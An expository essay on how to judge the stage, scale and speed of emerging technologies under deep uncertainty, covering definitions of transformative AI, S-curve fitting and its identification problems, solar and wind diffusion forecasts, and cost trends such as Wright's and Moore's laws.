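# Judging the scale and speed of an emerging technology under deep uncertainty

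## What has to be judged about a new technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform and how far it will spread. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the discipline arguably began in 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote a report on future weapons and aircraft for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, founded a few years later to advise the Air Force, developed methods for questioning panels of experts. Private firms took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s.

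The people who need such forecasts usually need them early. Investors put money into battery makers, grid planners order transmission lines that will stand for forty years, and governments decide what to regulate and whom to retrain, all before anyone can see how large the technology will become. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a technology can become locked in, meaning that changing course is very difficult once enough people depend on it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented for typewriters in 1878 and is still standard, although many people now think it is a poor layout.

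The National Research Council proposes judging a forecast by whether the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, since nobody can check a forecast's accuracy on the day it is made. The Council's first step in making a forecast is to frame the question. This is unusually hard for a new technology, partly because the common words for new technologies already imply answers.

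### Emerging technologies

*What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) found no agreed definition of the term. A search of publication titles for the phrase and its variants gave 2,201 records, of which 501 were from the social sciences. After following up references, the researchers had twelve studies that actually defined the term, and from these they drew five attributes of an emerging technology.

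| Attribute | Meaning | Definitions that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | A new working principle, or an old technology put to a new purpose | 2 |
| Relatively fast growth | Faster growth than other technologies in the same field, in funding, patents, firms or products | 3 |
| Coherence | An identity of its own, and a community of specialists, that last over time | 4 |
| Prominent impact | The potential to change one field, or the whole economy, considerably | 9 |
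| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Unknown odds for the possible outcomes, or an incomplete list of outcomes | 7 |

An emerging technology is a new, fast-growing technology whose eventual uses and effects are still uncertain. Impact, the last column of the table, is the attribute on which the twelve studies come closest to agreeing, and Rotolo and colleagues place it mostly in the future. Calling something an emerging technology is therefore already a forecast, and it is circular to argue that a technology will have large effects *because* it is emerging.

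Whether a technology counts as emerging also depends on the field and the observer. Wireless communication began as laboratory apparatus for measuring electromagnetic waves, and was later used to reach lighthouses that telegraph wires could not serve, then to carry voices, and then data. Each use was radically new to its field, although the underlying technology was not. Similarly, a scientist may regard a technology as long settled when an economist thinks it is about to matter. Rotolo and colleagues account for these differences by treating emergence as a process. Before emergence, novelty is high, growth has hardly begun, and rival communities still disagree about how to define the technology. During emergence, growth quickly takes off, the field becomes more coherent, and some of the uncertainty is resolved. Afterwards, growth steadies or declines, the technology is no longer novel, and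 analysts can perhaps attach probabilities to the outcomes. They sketch these changes as stylised curves that were not fitted to data, so the scheme helps to describe a technology's current position but cannot by itself predict when the next phase will begin.

### General-purpose and transformative technologies

Some technologies matter because they are so widely used. In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called these general-purpose technologies and listed three features: they spread to most sectors, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. Electricity is the usual example, followed by steam power and computers. Nuclear technology is important but usually doesn't qualify, because its effects stayed within a few domains such as warfare and power supply.

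"Transformative" is a looser word, and it causes more of the confusion in debates about artificial intelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to make it more precise by distinguishing three grades. All three require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. A narrowly transformative technology changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed war. A transformative technology changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and its main sign is a widespread rise in productivity. A radically transformative technology changes the trajectory of long-run measures of human progress. The only precedents they offer for this grade are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, each of which came from a cluster of technologies and social changes more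 than from a single invention.

Others reserve the word "transformative", when used without a qualifier, for the top grade. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Electricity is transformative in the first usage but not in this one. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most newcomers to the definition imagine something much smaller, and charts six measures of human welfare and power to correct them. Neither the Black Death nor the two world wars moved those measures as much as the industrial revolution did.

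Numerical thresholds help only in part, because definitions with similar numbers can measure different things. One of Karnofsky's more detailed criteria is AI that is *able* to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, as of 2016. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, also uses a threshold of half, but it requires AI that *replaces* people in at least half of economically useful work. A system could meet the first condition in a laboratory and take decades to meet the second, or never meet it, if customers, laws or wages kept people in their jobs. Anyone who calls a technology transformative has to state how much change would qualify, and whether the change must have happened or only be possible.

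### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for situations where the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. His example of something that is no real hazard, quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Limits of Numerical Probability*, is the bursting of bottles in a champagne cellar. If 2% burst, a producer who lays down 100,000 bottles should expect to lose 2,000. If the bottles burst independently, the standard deviation is only about 44, so the loss will almost always fall between 1,870 and 2,130. Not knowing which bottles will burst hardly matters, because the producer can add about 2% to the cost of each surviving bottle and treat the breakage as one more expense.

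A ministry that must decide how much to spend on retraining workers whom AI may displace by 2045 has no large set of similar cases to consult. Economists disagree about how the system works, including whether AI will mostly substitute for workers or mostly make them more productive. Even those who share a model assign different probabilities to the outcomes. Cabinet members who agreed on the model and the probabilities might still disagree about how much extra national income would make up for a given number of lost careers.

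This is deep uncertainty as defined in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probability distributions for the key quantities, or the value of the possible outcomes. This definition is wider than Knight's because it counts disagreement between people as well as one person's ignorance, and because it includes disputes about values, which data cannot settle. RAND's guide *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* keeps the same three parts and warns that planners who assume deep uncertainty does not exist end up with policies that are vulnerable to surprise.

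*Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies* (van Veen and Ortt, 2026) argues that uncertainty is a defining attribute of radically new technologies and changes as they develop, rather than a gap that research will eventually fill. On this account, forecasting works where the uncertainty is mainly epistemic, meaning that the answer exists but the analyst doesn't know it. Where the outcome still depends on choices nobody has made, the paper favors methods that explore several plausible futures.

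### Can a careful analyst always give a probability?

Many statisticians would say that this overstates the difficulty. On their view, an analyst has a probability for any event, however unprecedented. If a ticket pays $1 when the event happens, the analyst's probability is the price at which he or she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. The prices must also be consistent, since someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket on the event and 60 cents for a ticket against it spends $1.20 to collect exactly $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti built the theory of subjective probability on such reasoning between the world wars. The argument also applies to a ministry that declines to name a probability and spends nothing, because it has still acted as though the chance were small.

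Knight conceded much of this in advance. He wrote that people do express their opinions as so many successes in so many trials, and that in a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. But he added that such an estimate has its own degree of validity, which the person making it may recognise. The reply rests mostly on that last point, because people can estimate a probability, but their estimate may not stay stable long enough to support a decision.

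In 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at no less than 10%, a view he called moderately robust. He was highly confident that the probability was at least 1%. Consider a precaution that costs 5 units and saves 100 if the event occurs, so that it is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds 5%. At 10%, its expected net benefit is 100 × 0.10 − 5 = 5. At 1%, it is 100 × 0.01 − 5 = −4. Of his two figures, only the one he held with less confidence justifies the precaution.

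An analyst who still wants a single probability can average the two. With equal weights, the chance is 5.5% and the precaution yields an expected net gain of 0.5 units. With weights of 40 and 60, the chance is 4.6% and the precaution yields an expected net loss of 0.4. A small change in the weights therefore reverses the decision, and the analyst has even less evidence about the weights than about the original question. To avoid claiming more accuracy than the information allows, Lempert and colleagues point to work on imprecise probabilities, which keeps the rules of probability but uses ranges instead of single values. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel go further and argue that probabilities cannot be used at all for doubt about a model's structure or for cases where experts cannot agree on the odds.

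That last position seems too strong. Experts who disagree can each still give odds, and a range of odds is often enough to decide. If the precaution cost half a unit instead of 5, it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.5%. Both of Karnofsky's floors would exceed that threshold, so the argument over his confidence would not affect the decision. The objectors are right that analysts should state numbers, because doing so exposes a vague opinion to correction. But the sceptics are right about decisions that change within the range of numbers a reasonable person could defend, and emerging technologies involve many of these. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, the economist John Kay's summary of a book he wrote with Mervyn King, blames confusion and policy errors on the habit in modern finance and macroeconomics of treating risk and uncertainty as the same thing. An easy way to distinguish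 them is to check whether the decision changes within that range.

### Stage, scale and speed

Some of the difficulty of judging a new technology is avoidable, because people often ask several questions at once. "How far along is it?" is a question about stage, which is how far the technology has come towards its eventual level on some measure. "How big will it get?" is about scale, the eventual size of its use or effects. "How soon?" is about speed, the time it takes to move between two stated levels.

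A technology's stage depends on its eventual scale. If a measure stands at *x* today and will flatten out at a saturation level *L*, the stage is *x/L*. Solar power generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. That was half of its eventual share if solar levels off at 14%, but only a tenth if it levels off at 70%. Calling a technology "early" therefore implies a claim about its eventual size. We can measure speed so far without any view on *L*. Solar's share, for example, rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024.

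A new technology's capability, use and economic effect have to be measured in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) separates the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products, and both from the point at which it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. Tests and laboratory records track capability, shipments and user surveys track use, and national accounts and wage data show the economic effect, usually after a delay.

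Specialists tend to forecast the part they know. Sarma et al. observe that a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since one is predicting a capability and the other an effect. Unclear definitions can also lead to poor policy. In wargames in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined such AI and how much warning they thought they had. But even when colleagues with similar training use the same terms and look at the same data, they still reach very different conclusions.

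The most relevant measure depends on the decision. Security planning has to track capability, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it. Education and labour policy can be based on observed effects, because these leave more time to adjust.

### Is solar power early or mature?

Solar power shows how widely the measures can differ for one technology. One measure is cell efficiency, the fraction of the energy in sunlight that a cell turns into electricity. Physics limits an ordinary silicon cell to about 29.4%, because silicon cannot absorb the least energetic light and wastes part of the energy of the rest. The best laboratory cells have passed 27%, more than nine-tenths of the limit, so silicon solar has little room left to improve on this measure.

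The 7% above was solar power's share of electricity, which is only about a fifth of the energy that reaches end users. Solar therefore supplied something like 1.5% of that wider total, and few technologies with so small a share would be considered mature. The cost of solar modules has also fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of cumulative production since the 1970s, and no floor has yet appeared. Cells near their physical limit can still get cheaper, because manufacturers can use less material, cut thinner wafers and run larger factories without making the cells more efficient.

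Even whether solar cells are "near the limit" depends on what one counts as the technology. Tandem cells, which stack a second material on top of the silicon to catch light that silicon uses badly, have passed 34% efficiency in the laboratory, and their limit is about 45%. An engineer who makes silicon cells and one who makes tandems could therefore disagree about whether solar efficiency has room to grow without either being wrong about the physics. Judging whether solar power is early or mature requires specifying the measure first.

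### Writing the question down

In 1964 a RAND study asked its panel to list scientific breakthroughs they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. This was a good way to collect ideas, but each expert had to decide what counted as a breakthrough, so the answers would be hard to score later. To be marked right or wrong, a forecast needs at least a measure, a level, a date and a place.

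| | Solar power | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Solar's share of all electricity generated in a calendar year, from published statistics | 50% time horizon on one named set of software tasks |
| Level | At least 20% | At least 160 hours, or four working weeks |
| Date | 2030 | By 31 December 2027 |
| Place | The whole world | Any model on public sale in the United States |

Each entry can change the answer. If the place in the solar question were Hungary or Chile instead of the world, the answer would already be yes, since both passed 20% by 2024. If the measure were all energy instead of electricity, reaching 20% by 2030 would be close to impossible.

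The AI question uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, here half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR publishes such estimates. The level is relevant to decisions because, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off once AI systems can finish multiweek software projects on their own. The question specifies "on public sale" because a developer may hold a stronger model that it has not released, so the same question about models inside the laboratories could have an earlier answer. It specifies "one named set" because estimates from different task sets are not directly comparable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours; in November 2026 it put public models at up to 27 hours,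 on a new and harder set of tasks. Progress was plainly fast, but if the question did not name the task set, people could dispute the result.

A yes to that question would establish only that the capability exists. A finance ministry that cares about economic effect would need to ask a different question, such as whether output per hour in US businesses will grow by an average of at least 3% a year from 2027 to 2031, compared with a little over 2% since the Second World War. It would also need a separate argument about how much of any increase came from AI.

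## Reading the stage from the growth curve

An analyst can measure a technology's present level but not its saturation level *L*, which lies in the future. Technologies as different as canals and mobile phones spread along an S-curve, which accelerates to an inflection point, where growth is fastest, and then levels off. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American states, and forecasters have since used them to estimate *L* from a technology's growth so far. The curves fit finished histories extremely well, but they are much less reliable when a technology has only begun to spread, which is when people most want a forecast.

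### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve, the logistic, combines two assumptions. Existing users attract new ones, so growth is proportional to the level already reached. Room for growth also runs out, so growth is proportional to the fraction of *L* that remains unused. If *y* is the level at time *t* and *y′* is its rate of change, then

*y′ = k(1 − y/L)y*

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst used this equation in 1838 to describe populations. The parameter *k* is the growth rate the technology would have without a limit. The term in brackets limits growth. It is close to 1 while *y* is small, so it has little effect at first, and it falls to 0 as *y* approaches *L*.

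To solve the equation, put everything that contains *y* on one side, which gives *dy/(y(1 − y/L)) = k dt*, and split the left side into *dy/y + dy/(L − y)*. Integrating both sides yields

*ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀)*

and solving for *y* gives the curve itself:

*y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

Here *L* sets the height of the curve and *k* sets how steeply it climbs. The inflection point falls at date *t₀*, when the technology has reached half of *L*. The curve is symmetric about this point.

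Suppose a technology has one million users in year 0 and *k* = 0.4, so the number of users at first doubles about every 21 months. The table shows its users, in millions, if growth levels off at 100 million, if it levels off at 1,000 million, and if it has no limit.

| Year | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 15 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
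| 20 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

After five years the two S-curves are only 6% apart, although one will level off at ten times as many users as the other. After twenty years they have reached 97 and 749. The larger saturation level delays the inflection point by less than six years, from the middle of year 11 to early in year 17.

The early figures are so similar because a logistic curve starts out almost exponential whatever its saturation level. Dividing the solution above by the exponential that it follows at the start, *L* e^(*k*(*t* − *t₀*)), gives exactly 1 − *y/L*. The curve therefore falls below the exponential by a fraction equal to its stage, *y/L*. When a technology is at 5% of its saturation level, an analyst trying to estimate *L* has to detect a 5% shortfall in figures that may well be wrong by more than 5%.

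### Why early data cannot reveal the saturation level

In practice the problem is worse, because the analyst doesn't know *k* either. Raising *k* slightly, from 0.4 to 0.412, brings the curve with *L* = 100 to 7.3 in year 5, the same as the curve with *L* = 1,000, and the two never differ by more than 1.5% before then. By year 20 they are at 97 and 749, as before.

For any saturation level *L* well above the latest observation, we can adjust *k* and *t₀* in the same way so that the curve passes through nearly the same early points. As *L* increases, these curves approach pure exponential growth. Early measurements can't distinguish between them unless they are more precise than the tiny gaps between the curves. Statisticians say that *L* is poorly identified. This happens because the growth equation multiplies out to *y′ = ky − ky²/L*, where the only term containing *L* is *y/L* times the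 size of the other, and that ratio is small early on.

A curve that has almost flattened reveals little about how growth began unless the analyst assumes that its two halves mirror each other. To estimate the whole curve, the analyst needs observations from before the inflection point to well after it, by which time at least half the growth has happened.

One way around the problem is to estimate *L* from evidence other than the growth curve. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert treated cumulative oil production in the United States as an S-curve, so that annual production, which is the slope of that curve, would peak when about half the oil had been extracted. He predicted a peak around 1965 if the country had 150 billion barrels of extractable oil, and around 1970 if it had 200 billion. Both totals came from estimates of how much oil was in the ground. Production did peak in 1970,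 which made the forecast famous. But the total depended on how much oil companies could profitably extract, and hydraulic fracturing increased that amount. In 2018 American production passed its 1970 record.

Even data from both sides of an inflection point can mislead. Italy had recorded about 240,000 COVID-19 cases by the end of June 2020, and the total had almost stopped rising. A logistic curve would have fitted the data well and predicted a final total not far above 240,000. By 2023 the count had passed 25 million, after restrictions eased, new variants spread and testing expanded. The first S-curve had levelled off, but others followed. The same can happen with a technology when people find a new use for it or develop a much cheaper design.

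### How far off are early fits?

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the errors by simulation. Each simulated technology followed a logistic curve with a known saturation level, a *k* of 0.3 and random noise that moved the early observations by about 10%. Wagenvoort cut off the data at a chosen stage, fitted a curve to the last 50 annual observations, and compared the fitted saturation level with the true one, running 10,000 simulations for each cut-off.

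The fitting method used the logarithmic equation above. For the right value of *L*, a plot of ln(*y*/(*L* − *y*)) against time is a straight line, apart from the noise, so the computer tried different values of *L* and kept the one whose points lay closest to a line. This test was easier than real forecasting, because the forecaster knew the true form of both the curve and the noise, and no wars, subsidies or rival products interfered.

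At 5% diffusion, the median fitted saturation level was about 0.4 of the true one. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55. A forecaster who relied on the median fit would have put the technology at 12.5% of its eventual level instead of 5%, and its inflection point seven years away instead of ten. Forecasts from these fits followed the true curve until about 20% diffusion and then fell below it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve, although the estimates of *k* were roughly right throughout.

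A more common method chooses the curve with the smallest squared errors in the original units. On the same data, its median estimate was better, at about 0.7 of the true level, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true level, and a few enormous ones made the average far too high. A forecaster has only one history to fit and can't tell whether it will give an estimate that is too low or too high. Measuring more often, with 100 observations instead of 50, made the estimates at 5% diffusion less scattered, but they still contained almost no information about the later part of the curve.

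Marketing researchers had noticed something similar in real data. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines the Bass model, an S-curve for sales of new products in which some buyers act independently and others imitate. In published studies, the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted the product by the end of the data. Taken literally, such a fit implies that growth is about to end.

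The figure of 0.4 isn't a general conversion factor, because the bias depended heavily on the set-up. When Wagenvoort made the noise proportional to the level and kept it near 10%, the estimates were roughly unbiased even at early stages. With that noise raised to 25%, the estimates were too low again, but only until diffusion reached 10 to 15%. With very noisy data and only 20 observations, the median estimate was too high. The scatter of early estimates is a more dependable result than their downward bias. Poor identification easily explains the scatter, but it doesn't by itself explain why early estimates should usually be too low.

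*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curve forecasts of the number of scientific papers in more than 170 technical fields with forecasts from ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates a series from its own recent values and errors. The two did about equally well for most fields. For a minority of emerging technologies, however, the S-curves' percentage errors were about a hundred times larger, and the study recommended ARIMA as the simpler method. The size of that gap may not carry over to adoption, which is measured in users or sales rather than papers, but the failures came where one would expect them, in fields with little history.

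### Correcting the bias

Wagenvoort proposes a correction that relies on the growth rate and the noise being easier to estimate than the saturation level. It has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data, and record its growth rate, noise, saturation level and inflection date.
2. Simulate many artificial series with the same growth rate and noise but a known saturation level, cut them off at various stages, and fit a curve to each.
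3. Select the stage at which the artificial series appear to be as far from their inflection points as the real series does, and calculate the average ratio of fitted to true saturation level at that stage.
4. Divide the real series' fitted saturation level by this ratio, then estimate the other parameters again.

If the fitted level is 2,000 and fits to similar artificial series give only 40% of the true level on average, the corrected estimate is 2,000/0.4 = 5,000. In simulations at 5% diffusion, this correction brought the median estimate close to the true level, and the middle half of the estimates fell between about 0.6 and 1.25 times that level.

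The method assumes that the technology follows a single uninterrupted logistic curve, that the forecaster knows what kind of noise affects the data, and that the noise scales with the size of the technology. It also needs good estimates of the growth rate and the noise. When Wagenvoort doubled the noise, the corrected medians at 1 to 5% diffusion were still 30 to 80% of the true level.

The record of world solar capacity from 1975 to 2024 is noisier still, with estimated noise about five times that of the main simulations. In simulations with that much noise, the bias became erratic. The electric car data had only 15 annual observations. Wagenvoort applied the correction to both datasets and projected rapid growth to 2030, including a fivefold increase in solar capacity from its 2024 level, but presents these projections as demonstrations of the method. That seems right, because the correction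 shows that a low fitted ceiling may be an artefact but can't yet provide a trustworthy estimate to replace it.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future in California, is credited with the remark that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The usual explanation of Amara's law is psychological. People get excited about an invention, lose interest when it disappoints them, and then fail to notice its slow spread.

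Wagenvoort offers a statistical explanation. In the simulations, early fits tended to overestimate *k* slightly and underestimate *L* greatly. A forecast based on such a fit starts a little too high and ends far too low, even when the forecaster has no bias for or against the technology.

This accounts for the second half of Amara's law much better than the first. The early overestimates in the simulations were slight, whereas the disappointments people usually have in mind, such as those after the dot-com boom, were large. The law is also about a technology's effects, and most people who misjudged those never fitted a curve. Still, the statistical account may help explain why forecasters who did use curves kept underestimating technologies such as solar power.

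### Borrowing information from past technologies

The histories of other technologies may help when a technology's own history is too short to reveal much about its saturation level. Wagenvoort and three co-authors tried this with 120 technologies that had largely finished growing, ranging from medieval monasteries and canals to mobile phones. They first had to choose an S-curve, because curves that fit the past equally well can imply quite different futures.

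The main rival to the logistic is the Gompertz curve, *y = L exp(−exp(−k(t − t₀)))*, which Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 to describe human mortality. Its percentage growth rate falls from the very beginning, so it has no exponential phase, and its inflection point comes at 37% of *L* instead of 50%. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve, originally a model of how animals grow, includes both as special cases. It changes the brake in the logistic equation by adding an exponent, *β*:

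*y′ = k(1 − (y/L)^β)y*

With *β* = 1 this is the logistic, and as *β* approaches 0, with *k* rescaled to compensate, it approaches the Gompertz. The 120 histories suggested a value of about 2/3 for all technologies, which puts the inflection point at 46% diffusion. The choice of *β* matters early on. At 5% diffusion, the growth rate has fallen by 5% from its initial value on a logistic curve, but by about 14% on a curve with *β* = 2/3.

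When the researchers rescaled all 120 histories to the same height, steepness and date, this one curve explained 93% of the variation. That is evidence of a common shape, but the rescaling uses each technology's final level, which forecasters don't yet know. For forecasting, the researchers used Bayesian statistics. They started with a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each parameter, and then gave more weight to the values that fit the new technology's data. The priors for growth and noise reflected the 120 histories, and the prior for the saturation level was deliberately wide.

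The researchers then tested the method on past data. For each technology, they made a forecast using only the data up to a certain stage and compared it with what happened. At 5% diffusion, 68 of the technologies had the minimum of five observations. The typical error was less than a factor of two, even for forecasts decades ahead. The chosen curve was more accurate than the logistic at every forecast distance. The Gompertz was slightly better for short forecasts, but its long-range forecasts were systematically too low. The initial forecasts were overconfident about high outcomes, so the researchers widened the ranges until the outcomes fell inside them about as often as they should.

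This is good evidence against the idea that early forecasts are hopeless. It is consistent with the identification problem because the extra information comes from other technologies rather than the short series. However, a factor of two is a typical error, so many forecasts were worse. Although the researchers hid each technology's later data when forecasting it, they had used all 120 complete histories to choose *β*, shape the priors and set the widening, so forecasts for a technology outside the collection could be less accurate.

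A more serious limitation is how the technologies were selected. The researchers started with 1,362 series, many of them duplicates for different countries. They kept only series with at least ten observations, a reasonable record of early growth, and a latest level above 80% of the fitted saturation level. They also removed 34 series for which the estimated saturation looked wrong. Repeating the tests with a less filtered set of 154 technologies gave similar results, but these technologies had also passed the 80% test. The collection therefore contains only technologies that completed an S-curve. The factor of two applies to a new technology if it also completes one, and nobody knows at 5% diffusion whether it will.

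### What this means for solar and wind

Wagenvoort also applies the method to solar and wind power, which were not among the 120. He estimates that solar is at 2.2% of its eventual level, with a 90% range of 0.3 to 14%, and wind at 43%, with a range of 12 to 63%. Solar's growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, while wind's has apparently started to slow.

The percentages are easier to interpret as amounts of energy. Solar supplied about 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) in 2024. If that was 14% of its eventual level, solar will level off at about 14 PWh a year, less than half of the 31 PWh of electricity the world generated in 2024. If that was 0.3%, the eventual level is more than 600 PWh a year, several times all the useful energy people consume today. The data show that solar is far from its eventual level, but they leave that level very uncertain.

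For 2050, the thesis gives a median of 80 PWh from solar and a 90% range of 13 to 470. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a version of the forecast from August 2026, gives a median of 85 PWh and a range of 18 to 290. The median hardly changed between these two versions from the same year, but the upper end of the range fell by more than a third. For wind, both give a range of 4 to 17 PWh, and the thesis gives a median of about 5.

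Solar's upper range deserves particular caution for two reasons. Wagenvoort warns that when the data cover only the first 1% of a curve, the prior determines most of the forecast, and solar may be below 1%. Solar's median stage of 2.2% is also earlier than 5%, the earliest starting point in the main accuracy tests, so the method is more likely than not being used outside the conditions in which it was accurate to within a factor of two.

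A rival forecast is far lower. According to Labmate Online's *AI 'time machine' models wind and solar growth gap* (2026), researchers at Chalmers University of Technology used machine learning on data from more than 200 countries and estimated that solar would supply about 20% of the world's electricity in 2050, and onshore wind about 25%. A 20% share would reach 18 PWh, the bottom of Wagenvoort's newer range, only if the world generated nearly three times as much electricity as in 2024. The forecasts also differ on which of the two technologies will be larger.

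Part of the disagreement is about whether an S-curve suits technologies that depend so much on policy. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, June 2026) found that after a first peak in growth, wind and solar enter a long period of steady growth below that peak, with bursts of faster and slower expansion, rather than simply slowing towards saturation. In forecasts made from past data and checked against later years, the paper's own measures of these phases did better than fitted S-curve parameters. If this is right, a fall in annual installations may mean only that a subsidy has ended or that grid connections have fallen behind, not that the technology is past the halfway point.

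The world total can also hide what happens in individual countries. A sum of S-curves need not be an S-curve, and countries that start late can keep the total growing exponentially after the pioneers have slowed. If these later countries meet the same obstacles, a forecast from the world total would be too high. But they may also buy much cheaper panels and batteries, in which case a forecast from the pioneers would be too low. We can't tell from growth curves alone which effect is larger. The safest conclusion is that solar was still showing little sign of a slowdown in 2024, while wind was showing some.

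### Reading a curve in practice

Before fitting a growth curve, an analyst has to choose the right data series. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating total stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. In 2024, electric cars made up about 20% of new car sales worldwide but about 5% of cars on the road. A curve fitted to sales will reach its inflection point years before a curve fitted to the fleet.

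The next step is to fit several curves, each with a different fixed value of *L*, instead of estimating the best value by computer. The table does this for solar's share of world electricity. Each curve passes through the shares for 2015 and 2024, about 1% and 7%. The last row shows the recorded figures, which were not used to fit the curves.

| Curve | *L* | Share in 2020 | Growth of share in 2024 | Share in 2030 | Share in 2040 |
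|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 14% | 3.4% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Logistic | 35% | 3.1% | 21% | 18% | 32% |
| Logistic | 70% | 3.0% | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Bertalanffy-Richards, *β* = 2/3 | 70% | 3.1% | 22% | 19% | 49% |
| Gompertz | 70% | 3.4% | 18% | 15% | 32% |
| Recorded | | 3.2% | about 25% | | |

All five curves come close to the recorded share in 2020, so fit to past levels does not help choose between them. The recent growth rate is more informative. If solar were going to level off at 14%, its share should have grown by only 16% in 2024. It grew by about 25%, which counts strongly against that saturation level. This growth also counts against the Gompertz curve.

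The three remaining curves predict growth of 21 to 23%, and solar's growth varies from year to year by more than the gap between them. An analyst should therefore keep all three and report the range. If solar's eventual share is between 35 and 70%, it is between a tenth and a fifth of the way there, and the curves predict a share of 18 to 21% in 2030. That range includes 20%, so the curves don't answer the earlier question of whether solar will reach that share by 2030. All three underestimated growth in 2024, which is a reason to lean towards the upper end. For 2040 the range widens to 32–56%, because the choice of *L* matters much more by then.

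Forecasters can also reverse the procedure and ask how high *L* would have to be for a target to be realistic. Wagenvoort did this for the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, in which solar capacity rises from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 24.2 in 2050. With *L* fixed below about 25 terawatts, solar would probably miss the scenario's milestones, and with a higher *L* it would reach them early. People who disagree about the target can then argue directly about the saturation level.

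When saturation levels that differ several-fold fit the data equally well, the analyst should say that the data cannot distinguish between them, rather than average them into a single estimate of the stage. Growth data can often rule out a low value of *L*, as they did with 14%, because a technology close to its limit should already have slowed. They can rarely rule out a high value while growth is nearly exponential, so an upper bound on *L* has to come from other information. Solar's share of electricity cannot exceed 100%, and the number of people with a mobile phone cannot exceed the population, but the time horizon of AI systems has no obvious maximum.

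## Using trends in cost and performance

A technology can get cheaper and better for decades before many people buy it, so records of its cost and performance often go back further than records of its use. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price had fallen to 82 cents by 2013, when solar supplied less than 1% of the world's electricity.

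Many forecasters therefore extrapolate cost instead of use. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and noted that forecasters have not agreed on a best method. But two simple rules have done well in tests.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this to unit costs in general:

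*cost = a·x^(−w)*

Here *x* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *w* sets how quickly costs fall. The graph of this equation is an experience curve. Each doubling of *x* multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so if cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and *w* is about 0.32.

Moore's law relates technological progress to time. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. In the law's general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, or *cost = c₀·e^(μt)*, where *μ* is negative.

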